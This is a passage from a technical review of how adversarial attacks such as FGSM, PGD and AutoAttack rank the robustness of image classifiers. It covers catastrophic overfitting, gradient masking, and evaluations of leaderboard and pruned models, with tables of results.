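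Under FGSM, ADP ties for second place with standard adversarial training, but under BIM it falls to fifth, 36 points behind. Switching from FGSM to BIM also reduced the median perturbation needed to fool each model, from 0.039 to 0.030 for standard adversarial training but from 0.037 to 0.008 for ADP.

Rank correlation hardly registers this failure. Because each attack leaves one pair of models tied, the appropriate version of Kendall's tau is tau-b:

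$$\tau_b = \frac{C - D}{\sqrt{(N - T_1)(N - T_2)}} ,$$

where $N$ is the number of pairs and $T_1$ and $T_2$ are the numbers of pairs tied under each attack. Of the 28 pairs, 23 are concordant and 3 are discordant, so tau-b is 20/27, or 0.74. Without ADP it would be 0.88. A reader who saw only the 0.74 would conclude that FGSM ranks these models fairly well, which is true of the other seven.

BIM also overstates ADP's robustness. NAttack, a black-box attack that uses only the model's output scores, reduced ADP's accuracy to 2.4%, almost 10 points lower than BIM did with full access to the gradients. When a black-box attack is more effective than a gradient-based one, that is one sign of gradient masking. With standard adversarial training, accuracy under the two attacks differed by only 0.3 points.

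### Training against FGSM

FGSM can fail even more completely on a model that saw FGSM examples during training. Such training minimises the loss on FGSM's images, and Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, pointed out that there are two very different ways to achieve this. The network may have a low loss everywhere within the budget, which is the aim. Or it may satisfy

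$$L(x_{\text{FGSM}}) \ll \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(x+\delta) ,$$

which means that FGSM's image is harmless but other allowed images are not. The training loss is low in both cases. In the bad case, training has weakened the attack instead of strengthening the model.

Tramèr and colleagues found this in a large ImageNet network trained with a one-step attack similar to FGSM. They compared the directions of one-step and multi-step perturbations using cosine similarity, which is 1 for the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones. It averaged 0.13 for an ordinary network and 0.02 for the adversarially trained one. The trained network's gradients were larger on average than the ordinary network's, so they had not vanished, but they pointed the wrong way. Perturbations computed on a different, undefended network caused the trained network to make errors on 36.3% of images,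 compared with 26.6% for perturbations computed from its own gradients.

This masking can develop partway through training. *Regularizers for Single-step Adversarial Training* (2020) found that FGSM raised the loss about as much as PGD early on but much less later, once the loss surface had become sharply curved near the training images.

Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, named the sudden version catastrophic overfitting. Within a couple of epochs, a reasonably robust network drops to 0% accuracy under PGD while its accuracy under FGSM keeps improving. They trained CIFAR-10 networks in several ways at ε = 8/255 and tested them with PGD-50 and ten restarts:

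| Training attack | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD-50 |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM from the clean image | 85.18% | 0.00% |
| The same, stopped before the collapse | 71.14% | 38.86% |
| One step of 8/255 from a random start | 85.32% | 44.01% |
| One step of 10/255 from a random start | 83.81% | 46.06% |
| One step of 16/255 from a random start | 86.05% | 0.00% |
| Seven-step PGD | 82.46% | 50.69% |

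A step of 16/255 can move any pixel from one edge of the budget to the other, so every training image ends up at the edge. FGSM from the clean image has the same effect. Wong and colleagues suggest that a network trained only on changes of −ε, 0 and +ε becomes robust only to changes of those sizes. When they attacked a collapsed network with PGD, more of the successful changes were between zero and the limit. A random start followed by a moderate step produces these intermediate changes during training, which may be why this method worked.

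The random start turned out to be an unreliable cure. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, showed that it doesn't prevent catastrophic overfitting and that the randomness itself is not what matters. The method of Wong and colleagues also collapsed when Kim, Lee and Lee (2021), in *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Single-step Adversarial Training*, ran it for 200 epochs instead of 30. These are some of their CIFAR-10 results at 8/255, averaged over three seeds:

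| Training | Clean | FGSM | PGD-50 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step from a random start | 84.5% | 95.1% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| PGD-2 | 86.6% | 49.7% | 36.0% | 34.8% |
| PGD-7 | 84.4% | 51.5% | 40.5% | 39.4% |
| Kim and colleagues' method | 87.7% | 50.5% | 33.9% | 32.3% |

The collapsed network ranks first under FGSM, by more than 43 points, and last under AutoAttack. Across the nine training methods that Kim and colleagues compared, Kendall's tau-b between the two rankings is only 0.23. It rises to 0.59 when the collapsed method is excluded. Some of the remaining disagreement is probably noise, because the other eight methods scored within about 7 points of one another under FGSM.

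An accuracy of 95.1% can't be a robust accuracy, because the network gets only 84.5% of clean images right and the attacker can leave an image unchanged. FGSM must have turned some of the network's mistakes into correct answers. It computes the gradient from the correct label, so the perturbation can carry information about that label, and a network trained on such perturbations may learn to use it. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) offers a compatible explanation, comparing the collapse to a backdoor attack, in which a network learns to respond to a hidden trigger pattern instead of the image.

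Kim and colleagues also found the one-pixel example's pattern in real networks. They checked 100 points between each image and its FGSM version, and counted the images that the network classified correctly at both ends but incorrectly somewhere in between. Such images appeared at epoch 22, just as accuracy under PGD-7 collapsed. They disappeared when that accuracy temporarily recovered, and returned when it collapsed permanently.

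Their remedy divides the FGSM step into a few equal parts and trains on the smallest perturbation along it that causes an error. With three parts, it prevented the collapse, but the network was still slightly less robust than one trained with PGD-2. Checking intermediate points on one line seems to fix the overshooting but not to replace searching in other directions.

### Explanations from 2025 and 2026

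Researchers still disagree about the underlying cause. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) reports the same collapse with a one-step version of another attack, DeepFool, so the problem isn't specific to FGSM. The paper describes the collapse as overfitting to whichever weak attack is used in training.

Mehouachi and Jabari (2025), in *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio*, noticed that the collapse is common with l-infinity training and rare with l2 training. They attribute it to gradients concentrated in a few pixels, which they measure with

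$$\text{PR}_1 = \left(\frac{\|g\|_1}{\|g\|_2}\right)^2 .$$

PR₁ is 1 if only one pixel value has a nonzero gradient, and $n$ if all $n$ values have gradients of equal size. The angle θ between the gradient and FGSM's direction satisfies cos θ = $\sqrt{\text{PR}_1/n}$. For a CIFAR-10 image with 3,072 values and a PR₁ of 30, the angle would be about 84 degrees. FGSM would then make full-size changes to thousands of pixel values that hardly affect the loss.

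Mehouachi and Jabari tested this by training with norms between l2 and l-infinity. Norms close to l-infinity only delayed the collapse, while those closer to l2 prevented it but lowered l-infinity robustness. Their method therefore chooses the norm according to how concentrated the gradient is, and avoids the collapse without adding noise. This is good evidence that the shape of the training perturbation matters, though it doesn't prove that concentrated gradients start the collapse.

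*Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) points instead to the loss of features that several classes share. A collapsed network had lost almost all of them. But the comparison covers only three points in training (epoch 10, the best checkpoint and after the collapse), so the loss of these features could be a result of the collapse rather than its cause.

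Pan followed the collapse in much finer detail. In ordinary FGSM training on CIFAR-10, accuracy under PGD-10 fell from 45% to 0.5% in one epoch. Two copies of the network saved only 100 batches apart showed most of the change:

| Measurement | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under PGD-10 | 44% | 11% |
| Clean accuracy | 73% | 80% |
| Cosine similarity between the training attack and PGD-10 | 0.82 | 0.00 |

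Pan also moved the weights in small steps from a robust average of recent weights to the collapsed network. The training loss varied by at most 7.5%, while robustness fell by 69% to 77%, so minimizing the loss does almost nothing to reverse the collapse. The safeguard that prevented the collapse in Pan's four runs resets the weights to their running average whenever PGD-10 accuracy on held-out images drops by more than 8 points. With plain FGSM training, it raised robust accuracy only to about 38%, because the running average also deteriorates in that case.

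The gap between FGSM and PGD accuracy did not reliably predict the collapse, since gaps of 15 points also occurred in healthy runs. The two attack directions began to diverge 200 to 300 batches before the collapse, but checking once per epoch would usually miss that.

### How robust are the fast methods now?

One-step training can now come close to multi-step training if something prevents the collapse. *SORA* (2026) groups the remedies into added randomness, penalties on the network's behaviour and changes to the step size. These are some of the CIFAR-10 results from Pan and Yao, who used the same architecture and training schedule throughout:

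| Training method | PGD-50 | AutoAttack | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-step, with averaged weights | 54.17% | 50.49% | 7,027 s |
| NuAT | 54.63% | 50.10% | 2,937 s |
| LIET | 55.97% | 49.99% | 2,605 s |
| FGSM-RS (random start) | 48.27% | 43.09% | 1,902 s |
| SSAT | 51.46% | 38.33% | 2,121 s |
| Plain FGSM | 42.49% | 37.28% | 1,996 s |

Plain FGSM training reaches 37.28% here, rather than the zero Wong and colleagues found, because Pan and Yao average the weights and keep the checkpoint that does best under PGD-10. The score therefore partly measures how well this procedure rescues a network that would otherwise collapse.

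Kim and colleagues, who proposed SSAT, found that its accuracy under PGD-50 and AutoAttack differed by less than 2 points, but in Pan and Yao's tests the gap is 13 points. The two groups trained their models differently (Pan and Yao used averaged weights and softened labels, for example), so the larger gap may come from combining SSAT with other techniques and not from SSAT alone. Either way, preventing the collapse under PGD did not make accuracy under PGD a reliable measure of robustness.

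The best method on one dataset can also fail on another. NuAT leads the one-step methods on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, but on CIFAR-100 it drops to 14.41%, below plain FGSM training at 16.62%. LIET reaches 26.64% on CIFAR-100, close to the 26.90% of multi-step training with averaged weights.

### What an FGSM result can establish

A low accuracy under FGSM shows that a model is weak, but a high one is only weak evidence that it is robust. DeepDefense scored 9.2% under FGSM at 8/255, so its true robust accuracy there is at most 9.2%. The undefended network in the same benchmark kept 21.6% accuracy under FGSM but none under BIM.

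FGSM is useful for quickly eliminating weak models from a large set, but it shouldn't be used to rank the rest. Claims that sparse networks are more robust call for the same caution when they are based only on FGSM.

FGSM can also expose a faulty evaluation with very little compute. If accuracy under FGSM is higher than clean accuracy, or rises as ε grows, it can't be the model's true robust accuracy. And if FGSM makes the model misclassify images that it still classifies correctly after a long PGD run at the same ε, the PGD attack needs fixing before anyone reports its result.

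## Does PGD rank models as stronger attacks do?

PGD usually ranks sound adversarially trained models in the same order as stronger attacks do, but it can also rank an ineffective defence first. Among 25 CIFAR-10 models that Croce and Hein tested in 2020, the one that ranked first under a 100-step PGD attack had a robust accuracy of 86% under that attack and zero under AutoAttack. PGD failed even with 100 steps because its loss function gave it no useful gradient.

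### AutoAttack's four parts

AutoAttack runs four attacks and counts an image as robust only if all four fail. Croce and Hein fixed every setting in advance, so a researcher can't weaken the test by tuning it badly.

| Part | Standard run | Uses gradients? | Largest shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD, cross-entropy loss | 100 steps | Yes | 89 points |
| Auto-PGD, targeted DLR loss | 9 × 100 steps | Yes | Under 12 points |
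| FAB, targeted | 9 × 100 steps | Yes | 59 points |
| Square Attack | 5,000 queries | No | 70 points |

The last column gives the largest gap, across 49 models, between each part's result and the best part's result on the same model. Three of the four parts fail badly on at least one model.

The first part combines Auto-PGD, whose step-size rule appears above, with the usual cross-entropy loss. A network gives each class $i$ a score $z_i$, called a logit, and turns the logits into probabilities $p_i = e^{z_i}/\sum_j e^{z_j}$. The loss is $-\log p_y$, where $y$ is the correct class, and its gradient is

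$$\nabla_x L = (p_y - 1)\,\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{i \neq y} p_i\,\nabla_x z_i .$$

If the network is extremely confident, $p_y$ is almost 1 and every other probability is almost 0, so the whole gradient nearly vanishes. For example, if three classes have logits of 5, 3 and 1 and the first is correct, $p_y$ is 0.87 and the gradient is usable. Multiplying all the logits by 100 doesn't change the network's decisions, but $p_y$ now differs from 1 by about $10^{-87}$, which single-precision arithmetic rounds to zero. The gradient is then zero and so is its sign, so the attack never moves.

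This happened with a CIFAR-10 model by Atzmon and colleagues. At ε = 0.031, it kept 78.9% accuracy under cross-entropy PGD at all three step sizes that Croce and Hein tried, compared with 81.3% on clean images. Its gradients were zero for almost every pixel value. Dividing its logits by a constant, which changes none of its predictions, made the same attack far more effective. AutoAttack reduced the original model's accuracy to 40.2%.

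The second part avoids the problem with the difference-of-logits-ratio (DLR) loss:

$$L_{\text{DLR}} = \frac{\max_{i\neq y} z_i - z_y}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}} ,$$

where $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the largest and third-largest logits. Multiplying every logit by 100 multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by 100, and the factor cancels. Adding a constant to every logit changes nothing either, because both the top and the bottom are differences. For logits of 5, 3 and 1 the loss is −2/4, or −0.5, and for 500, 300 and 100 it is −200/400, which is the same. The loss becomes positive when the model makes a mistake.

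An older alternative, the margin loss of Carlini and Wagner, uses only the numerator of the DLR loss. Its value still changes when the logits are rescaled, though not when the same constant is added to all of them. In Croce and Hein's tests, it was up to 21 points worse than the DLR loss on a single model and never more than 5 points better.

AutoAttack uses a targeted version of the DLR loss, which pushes the image towards one chosen wrong class $t$:

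$$L_{\text{DLR},t} = \frac{z_t - z_y}{z_{(1)} - \tfrac{1}{2}\big(z_{(3)} + z_{(4)}\big)} .$$

The targeted attack tries the nine wrong classes with the highest scores on the clean image, which on CIFAR-10 are all the wrong classes. An untargeted attack may keep moving the image toward the class that is closest at the start, even if another would be easier to reach. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, targeting lowered accuracy in 35 of 36 comparisons, in one case by 12.5 points.

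FAB (fast adaptive boundary attack) is a minimum-norm attack, like FMN. It treats the boundary between the correct class and one target class as flat and looks for the smallest change that crosses it. Because it uses the logits rather than a loss, it can succeed where Auto-PGD performs poorly. It was the strongest component attack on both of Wang and Zhang's networks in the comparison. On another network, however, accuracy was 58.1% under FAB and 0.5% under the targeted DLR attack.

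Square Attack makes random changes to square patches of the image and keeps those that help. It uses only the model's output scores, so misleading gradients can't affect it. Its advantage is clearest against k-winners-take-all, a defence that makes the network's output jump as the image changes. FAB found no adversarial examples for this model, and the targeted DLR attack left it with 32.3% accuracy, while Square Attack left it with 20.4%. Square Attack was also the strongest attack in the ensemble on all nine MNIST models.

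The parts also break different images. On one of Wang and Zhang's networks, the best single part reduced accuracy to 29.1%, and all four together reduced it to 26.9%.

### How the order changed in 2020

Croce and Hein applied AutoAttack to more than 50 models from 35 papers. Of the 49 models without a random component, all but one had lower robust accuracy than their developers had reported. Thirteen lost more than 10 percentage points, and eight lost more than 30.

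The developers had used many different attacks, so their figures don't isolate the effect of PGD. But Croce and Hein also ran one standard PGD attack on every model, with 100 steps of ε/4, five restarts and the cross-entropy loss. These are the six models that ranked highest under it, out of 25 tested on CIFAR-10 at 8/255:

| Model | PGD-100 | Rank | AutoAttack | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pang and colleagues, no adversarial training | 85.73% | 1 | 0.00% | 25 |
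| Adversarial interpolation | 71.42% | 2 | 36.45% | 17 |
| Bilateral adversarial training | 69.10% | 3 | 26.93% | 22 |
| Feature scattering | 66.79% | 4 | 36.64% | 16 |
| Carmon and colleagues, extra unlabelled data | 61.86% | 5 | 59.53% | 1 |
| Alayrac and colleagues, extra unlabelled data | 60.72% | 6 | 56.03% | 2 |

The four models that PGD ranks highest all finish in the bottom half under AutoAttack, and the model that AutoAttack ranks first comes fifth under PGD. Overall, the two attacks agree on the order of only 182 of 300 pairs of models, a Kendall's tau of 0.21. Two random orders would agree on about 150.

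The same tables show how well each kind of attack would have ranked the 25 models by itself:

| Attack used alone | Pairs reversed, out of 300 | Tau with AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| PGD-100, cross-entropy | 118 | 0.21 |
| Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | 116 | 0.23 |
| Square Attack | 109 | 0.27 |
| PGD-100, DLR | 63 | 0.58 |
| FAB, targeted | 24 | 0.84 |
| Auto-PGD, targeted DLR | 3 | 0.98 |

Improving the step-size rule without changing the loss barely affects the ranking. Replacing cross-entropy with the DLR loss nearly halves the reversals, and adding targets and Auto-PGD removes almost all the rest. Some of the agreement in the last row is automatic, because the targeted DLR attack is one of AutoAttack's four attacks and usually the strongest of them on CIFAR-10. But being part of AutoAttack doesn't guarantee agreement, since two of the other three attacks rank the models very badly.

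Eight of the 25 models account for most of the poor overall agreement. They each lose more than 10 points between PGD and AutoAttack, while the other 17 lose between 0.8 and 8.9. Among those 17, tau is 0.90, with seven of 136 pairs reversed. Five of the seven reversals involve one model, trained with a method called MMA, which loses 8.9 points. Without that model, tau is 0.97. The other two involve the standard network of Mądry and colleagues, which scores about a point below two faster-trained networks under PGD but above them under AutoAttack.

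So in 2020 cross-entropy PGD was a good way to rank models with useful gradients, but its results didn't show which models those were. High clean accuracy was a strong hint that a model's PGD result was unreliable. Seven of the 25 models were at least 89.9% accurate on clean images, and six of them lost more than 10 points when stronger attacks replaced PGD. The seventh couldn't lose that much because its accuracy under PGD was only 1.9%. High clean accuracy is no longer such a warning sign, since several of the best models on the RobustBench leaderboard have clean accuracies above 92%.

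PGD's estimate of robustness can depend heavily on the loss. With the same step size and number of restarts, PGD-100 left Pang and colleagues' model with 85.7% accuracy using cross-entropy and 0.5% using the margin loss. One run with a second loss would have revealed that cross-entropy overestimated the model's robustness.

In one case, a certified lower bound on robust accuracy proves that PGD ranked two models in the wrong order. On MNIST at ε = 0.3, robust accuracy under cross-entropy PGD was 98.8% for a model by Atzmon and colleagues and 95.2% for one by Zhang and colleagues. But Zhang and colleagues' model is certified to have a robust accuracy of at least 93.3%, while Square Attack reduced the other model's to 90.9%. Zhang and colleagues' model is therefore more robust by at least 2.4 points. Its AutoAttack score was 94.0%, which is at most 0.7 points above its true robust accuracy.

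Models with a random component also changed order. In their developers' tests on CIFAR-10, the defence ME-Net with adversarial training had 52.8% robust accuracy, and an ensemble by Wang and colleagues had 51.5%. Under AutoAttack, the ensemble had 45.6% and ME-Net had 26.3%.

### Rankings of leaderboard models

A newer comparison is much kinder to PGD. Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks*, tested 29 adversarially trained models from the top of the RobustBench leaderboards, with budgets of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and 4/255 on ImageNet. Their tables give these agreements between 100-step cross-entropy PGD and AutoAttack:

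| Dataset | Models | Pairs reversed | Tau |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 2 of 45 | 0.91 |
| CIFAR-100 | 8 | 2 of 28 | 0.86 |
| ImageNet | 11 | 1 of 55 | 0.96 |

These models are on the list because they did well under AutoAttack, so the sample leaves out the kind of defence that PGD misjudges most. A new, untested defence is more like the defences of 2020 than the models on this list.

On CIFAR-10, PGD overstates the robust accuracy of nine of the ten models by 2.2 to 3.0 points compared with AutoAttack, but both attacks rank those nine in the same order. PGD overstates the tenth, listed as "Mixing", by 6.9 points, and ranks it first, while AutoAttack ranks it third. A model with the same label leads on ImageNet under both attacks, but its lead is 8.1 points under PGD and only 1.1 under AutoAttack.

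Xie and colleagues propose a different loss, the probability margin:

$$L_{\text{pm}} = p_{\max} - p_y ,$$

where $p_{\max}$ is the highest probability among the wrong classes. Its gradient turns out to be a weighted sum of two cross-entropy gradients:

$$\nabla_x L_{\text{pm}} = p_y\,\nabla_x L_{\text{ce}} + p_{\max}\,\nabla_x L_{\text{cet}} .$$

The first term lowers the probability of the correct class, and the second raises that of the leading wrong class. While the model is confident, the first term dominates and the attack can move towards several wrong classes at once. As one wrong class approaches the correct class in probability, the second term gains weight and the attack concentrates on that wrong class.

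Their full method, the probability margin attack (PMA), has two stages. For the first 25 of 100 steps it uses only one of the loss's two terms, $p_{\max}$ or $-p_y$, to reach a useful starting point, and then it switches to the whole loss. In each stage the step size falls smoothly from 2ε towards zero.

Changing PGD's loss to the probability margin was enough to correct the ranking. Plain PGD then put all 29 models in the same order as AutoAttack within each dataset, and so did PMA. Model accuracies under PMA were also within 0.4 points of those under AutoAttack, and PMA took about 3% as long to run.

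That doesn't make PMA a safe replacement for AutoAttack on an unfamiliar defence. Its loss depends on probabilities, so it should have the same weakness as cross-entropy. If $p_y$ rounds to 1 and the other probabilities round to 0, both terms of the gradient are zero. The Atzmon model had this problem, but none of the 29 leaderboard models seems to, so testing on them can't show how well PMA works when it occurs.

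Xie and colleagues also combined PMA with 16 other attacks on the ten CIFAR-10 models. Nine models scored 0.07 to 0.18 points lower than under AutoAttack, and Mixing scored 0.99 points lower. Mixing drops from third place to fifth with 67.07%, behind two models with 67.57% and 67.20%. It trails the second of these by only 13 images in 10,000, so the two are practically tied. Still, Mixing ranks first, third or fifth depending on the strength of the attack, and each stronger attack lowers its score more than its rivals' scores.

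### A weaker test on 326 ImageNet models

Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, compared 326 ImageNet models on nine qualities, one of which was adversarial robustness. Most of the models had no adversarial training. The robustness score combines FGSM and 10-step PGD at 8/255:

$$\text{AR} = \sqrt{\frac{A_{\text{FGSM}}}{A} \cdot \frac{A_{\text{PGD}}}{A}} ,$$

where $A$ is clean accuracy and the other two are accuracies under attack. Dividing by $A$ gives the share of its clean accuracy that a model keeps. (The printed formula for PGD uses ε as the step size and has no projection, which is probably a simplification.)

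They then repeated the evaluation with AutoAttack and found a rank correlation of 0.64 between the two scores. This is evidently Spearman's coefficient, which they use elsewhere in the paper. It correlates the models' positions in the two rankings and is usually higher than Kendall's tau on the same data. If the scores had a bell-shaped joint distribution, 0.64 would correspond to a tau of about 0.46, meaning that the two evaluations would order roughly 73% of model pairs the same way.

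The average scores for some groups of models are more revealing:

| Group | FGSM and PGD score | AutoAttack score |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training, 19 architectures | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| A3 recipe, 100 epochs | 0.32 | 0.05 |
| A2 recipe, 300 epochs | 0.41 | 0.05 |
| A1 recipe, 600 epochs | 0.47 | 0.05 |
| Adversarial training, 11 models | 0.52 | 0.68 |

A1, A2 and A3 are training recipes for the same 19 architectures as in the first row. They use a modern optimiser and stronger data augmentation, but no adversarial examples. A1 is almost as good as adversarial training by the first score, but hardly better than standard training by the second.

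The adversarially trained models in the table score higher under AutoAttack than under PGD, 0.68 against 0.52. That should be practically impossible at the same epsilon, because AutoAttack includes a stronger version of PGD. Hesse and colleagues give 8/255 for FGSM and PGD, but they probably ran AutoAttack at 4/255, the usual budget for ImageNet. In their AutoAttack results, two adversarially trained networks, a Swin-B and a ConvNeXt-B, score 0.74 and 0.73. What appear to be the same networks keep a similar 71% of their clean accuracy at 4/255 in the tables of Xie and colleagues. The correlation of 0.64 therefore seems to reflect a change of budget as well as a change of attack.

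The difference in epsilon makes the A1 result look worse for PGD. If FGSM accuracy is no higher than clean accuracy, a combined score of 0.47 means that the A1 models kept at least 0.47², or 22%, of their clean accuracy under PGD-10. Under AutoAttack they kept 5%, apparently with half the budget. A larger budget can only lower true robustness, so at 8/255 they would truly keep 5% or less, and PGD-10 must have overstated the share they kept by at least 17 percentage points.

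Hesse and colleagues suggest that the A1 recipe moves decision boundaries further from the images. That should also have helped at 4/255, but it didn't. The effect of longer training doesn't fit their explanation either. From A3 to A1, the first score rises from 0.32 to 0.47 while the AutoAttack score stays at 0.05, so longer training appears to make the models harder for PGD to attack without making them more robust.

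Gradient masking is the more likely cause, and the training objective may produce it. The A recipes treat classification as separate yes-or-no questions, one for each class. Softmax cross-entropy, which FGSM and PGD use, makes the classes compete for probability, so it may guide these attacks poorly on networks trained without that competition. Running PGD with the DLR loss on the A1 models would be a simple test.

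Two smaller conclusions also depend on the attack. Semi-supervised training raises the first score from 0.13 to 0.20, and self-supervised pre-training followed by full fine-tuning raises it from 0.16 to 0.24. Under AutoAttack, neither method changes the score at two decimal places. The comparison of convolutional networks with transformers lists the same figures, 0.11 and 0.20, in both columns, which looks like a copying error and is best ignored.

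Hesse and colleagues still prefer the weaker test because AutoAttack hardly distinguishes between models without adversarial training, nearly all of which score below 0.1. AutoAttack also makes robustness dominate their overall ranking, which measures each quality in standard deviations from the average model. Under AutoAttack, the average robustness score is 0.04 and the standard deviation is 0.03, so an adversarially trained model that scores 0.7 is 22 standard deviations above average. As a result, the five best models overall are all adversarially trained.

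The flattening makes ordinary networks hard to compare. But a weak attack at 8/255 separates them partly by how well they resist that particular attack, as A1 shows. A strong attack at a much smaller epsilon would also spread the models out, and the differences would be more likely to reflect robustness. The problem with the overall ranking comes from how it scales the scores, and Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that different weights would fix it.

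### Which attacks come closest to the best known result?

*AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2025) compared attacks instead of models. It tested 102 implementations of 20 gradient-based attacks and allowed each at most 2,000 forward and backward passes per image. For each image, it recorded the smallest successful perturbation that any attack found. A hypothetical best attack would find all of these perturbations, and its robustness curve is the standard against which the real attacks are measured.

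Let $\rho$ be a model's clean accuracy and $\varepsilon_0$ the budget at which the best attack reduces accuracy to zero. If $S_a$ is the area under the robustness curve for attack $a$, and $S_*$ the area for the best attack, the optimality of $a$ on that model is

$$\frac{\rho\,\varepsilon_0 - S_a}{\rho\,\varepsilon_0 - S_*} .$$

Suppose clean accuracy is 0.9 and $\varepsilon_0$ is 10/255, so the full rectangle has an area of 9 in units of 1/255. If the best attack leaves an area of 3 and another attack leaves 3.6, the second attack's optimality is (9 − 3.6)/(9 − 3), or 90%. An attack that never succeeds within $\varepsilon_0$ scores zero.

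These are some of the l-infinity results, averaged over five CIFAR-10 models:

| Attack | Optimality |
|---|---|
| Auto-PGD, targeted | 97.6% |
| Auto-PGD | 97.5% |
| BIM | 94.6% |
| PGD | 93.2% |
| FGSM | 62.9% |

Averaged over the five models, PGD is only 4.4 points behind the leading attack. But an average doesn't show whether an attack can rank the models, because it could hide a shortfall of 35 points on one model and none on the other four. One of the five is the k-winners-take-all defence, on which gradient attacks are known to do badly.

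Results also depend on how an attack is implemented. On ImageNet, Auto-PGD scored 97.0% in the AdvLib library and 39.1% in its original version. Cinà and colleagues point out that AdvLib uses the DLR loss by default, while the original uses cross-entropy. The loss may not fully explain the gap, because the two versions did about equally well on CIFAR-10. A third version, in the ART library, scored 77.5% on CIFAR-10. With l1 perturbations it scored 25.6%, compared with 90.9% for the original, because it makes five random starts instead of one and used up its passes before it could try smaller budgets.

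No attack reached 100%, so even the best one misses smaller perturbations that some other attack finds, which supports using ensembles. However, AttackBench covers only gradient-based attacks, so its "best known result" would overstate the robustness of a model that only a black-box attack can break.

### Where AutoAttack falls short

Croce and Hein present AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences. It uses the same settings for every model, which makes comparisons fair but means it cannot adjust to anything unusual about a particular defence. The designer of an adaptive attack studies how the defence works and changes the loss, the gradient calculation or the search accordingly. Athalye and colleagues did this when they replaced thermometer encoding with a smooth approximation.

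AutoAttack needs some adaptation to give sensible results on random defences. Croce and Hein averaged 20 gradients at each Auto-PGD step and 20 outputs at each Square Attack step. FAB was unsuitable because it stops so close to the decision boundary that the next random draw can undo the misclassification. On JEM-10, one such model, accuracy was 63.1% under FAB and 11.7% under Auto-PGD with cross-entropy loss. Cross-entropy was the best loss for these models because it keeps lowering confidence in the correct class after the first error, which makes the error more likely to persist on the next draw.

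Running one of AutoAttack's attacks for longer can also lower a model's score. The k-winners-take-all model scored 18.5% under AutoAttack. When Croce and Hein raised Square Attack's limit to 10,000 queries and added ten random restarts, the model scored 8.0% on 500 images under that attack alone. Sampling error on 500 images is about 1.2 points at that level, so AutoAttack's standard run had overstated the model's robustness by roughly 10 points. Two defences with AutoAttack scores a few points apart could swap ranks under a longer attack, particularly if gradients are useless on one of them.

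A black-box attack is a good way to check a PGD ranking, though it would produce a poor ranking by itself. If Square Attack breaks more images than PGD, that is a sign of gradient masking. Among the 25 CIFAR-10 models, this happened on five of the eight that lost more than 10 points under AutoAttack and on none of the other 17. The check missed three of the eight, so a model that passes it may still lose that much under AutoAttack.

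Square Attack's ranking differs from AutoAttack's mainly at the top. The model ranked first has 71.4% accuracy under Square Attack but 0.3% under AutoAttack, and the next two are adversarial interpolation and bilateral adversarial training. Among AutoAttack's ten best models, Square Attack reverses only one pair, whose scores are 0.08 points apart. Even for a service that hides its gradients, Square Attack scores are only upper bounds on robust accuracy, and the k-winners-take-all result shows how far they can fall when the attacker is allowed more queries.

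## Does the ranking of pruned models depend on the evaluation budget?

The ranking of pruned models depends on the evaluation budget more than the ranking of the leaderboard models above does. Pruning methods often produce networks that score within a point or two of one another, so a different epsilon or a stronger attack can easily reorder them. Retraining can too, which makes it hard to tell how much the budget itself matters.

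### An audit of 26 pruning methods

Adversarial pruning methods remove most of a network's weights while trying to keep the robustness it gained from adversarial training. *Adversarial Pruning* (Piras, Pintor and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 26 of these methods and checked how their developers had measured robustness. It counted only 9 whose developers had used AutoAttack, though its table ticks ten, two of which come from the same paper. The others relied mainly on PGD, three of them with fewer than ten steps. Only HYDRA's developers tested several values of epsilon, and nobody published a full robustness curve. Most of the methods are newer than AutoAttack, so timing usually doesn't explain why it wasn't used. Even the papers that used AutoAttack often ran it on a few selected networks and relied on PGD for the rest.

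Piras and colleagues then retrained the 11 methods with usable code and ran AutoAttack on the full test sets at 8/255. With two datasets, two architectures and three sparsities, this came to 168 networks, although some on SVHN failed to train. These are the results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 when the methods remove individual weights:

| Method | How it prunes | 90% sparse | 95% sparse | 99% sparse |
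|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlyingBird | Removes and regrows weights during training | 46.49% | 46.10% | 42.02% |
| HARP | Learns which weights matter and how much to prune each layer | 45.40% | 45.69% | 45.50% |
| PwoA | Trains the pruned network to imitate a robust dense one | 45.35% | 41.25% | 28.95% |
| R-ADMM | Trains towards sparsity, then removes the smallest weights | 43.68% | 42.56% | 37.21% |
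| RobustBird | Picks a sparse network early in training, then trains it | 43.35% | 44.60% | 37.08% |
| HYDRA | Learns an importance score for each weight | 43.34% | 42.45% | 38.80% |
| TwinRep | Trains each weight as a product of two numbers | 42.93% | 41.47% | 36.10% |
| Li and colleagues | Finds a sparse network, then trains it from scratch | 41.31% | 39.29% | 31.37% |
| MAD | Removes the weights that matter least under attack | 41.10% | 38.96% | 29.26% |
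| RST | Finds a robust part of an untrained random network | 14.31% | 16.76% | 15.16% |

FlyingBird and HARP take the top two places at every sparsity. Both determine how much to prune in each layer, which Piras and colleagues think explains the methods' lead. The order of the other methods depends heavily on sparsity. PwoA falls from third place at 90% to ninth at 99%, and Kendall's tau between the rankings at those two sparsities is only 0.6.

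This ranking compares the finished networks rather than the pruning techniques. HARP started from a dense network with 49.5% robust accuracy, and R-ADMM from one with 44.4%. Pruning to 90% lowered HARP's robust accuracy by 4.1 points and R-ADMM's by only 0.7, but HARP still finished ahead because it started so much higher.

### A different leader at each epsilon

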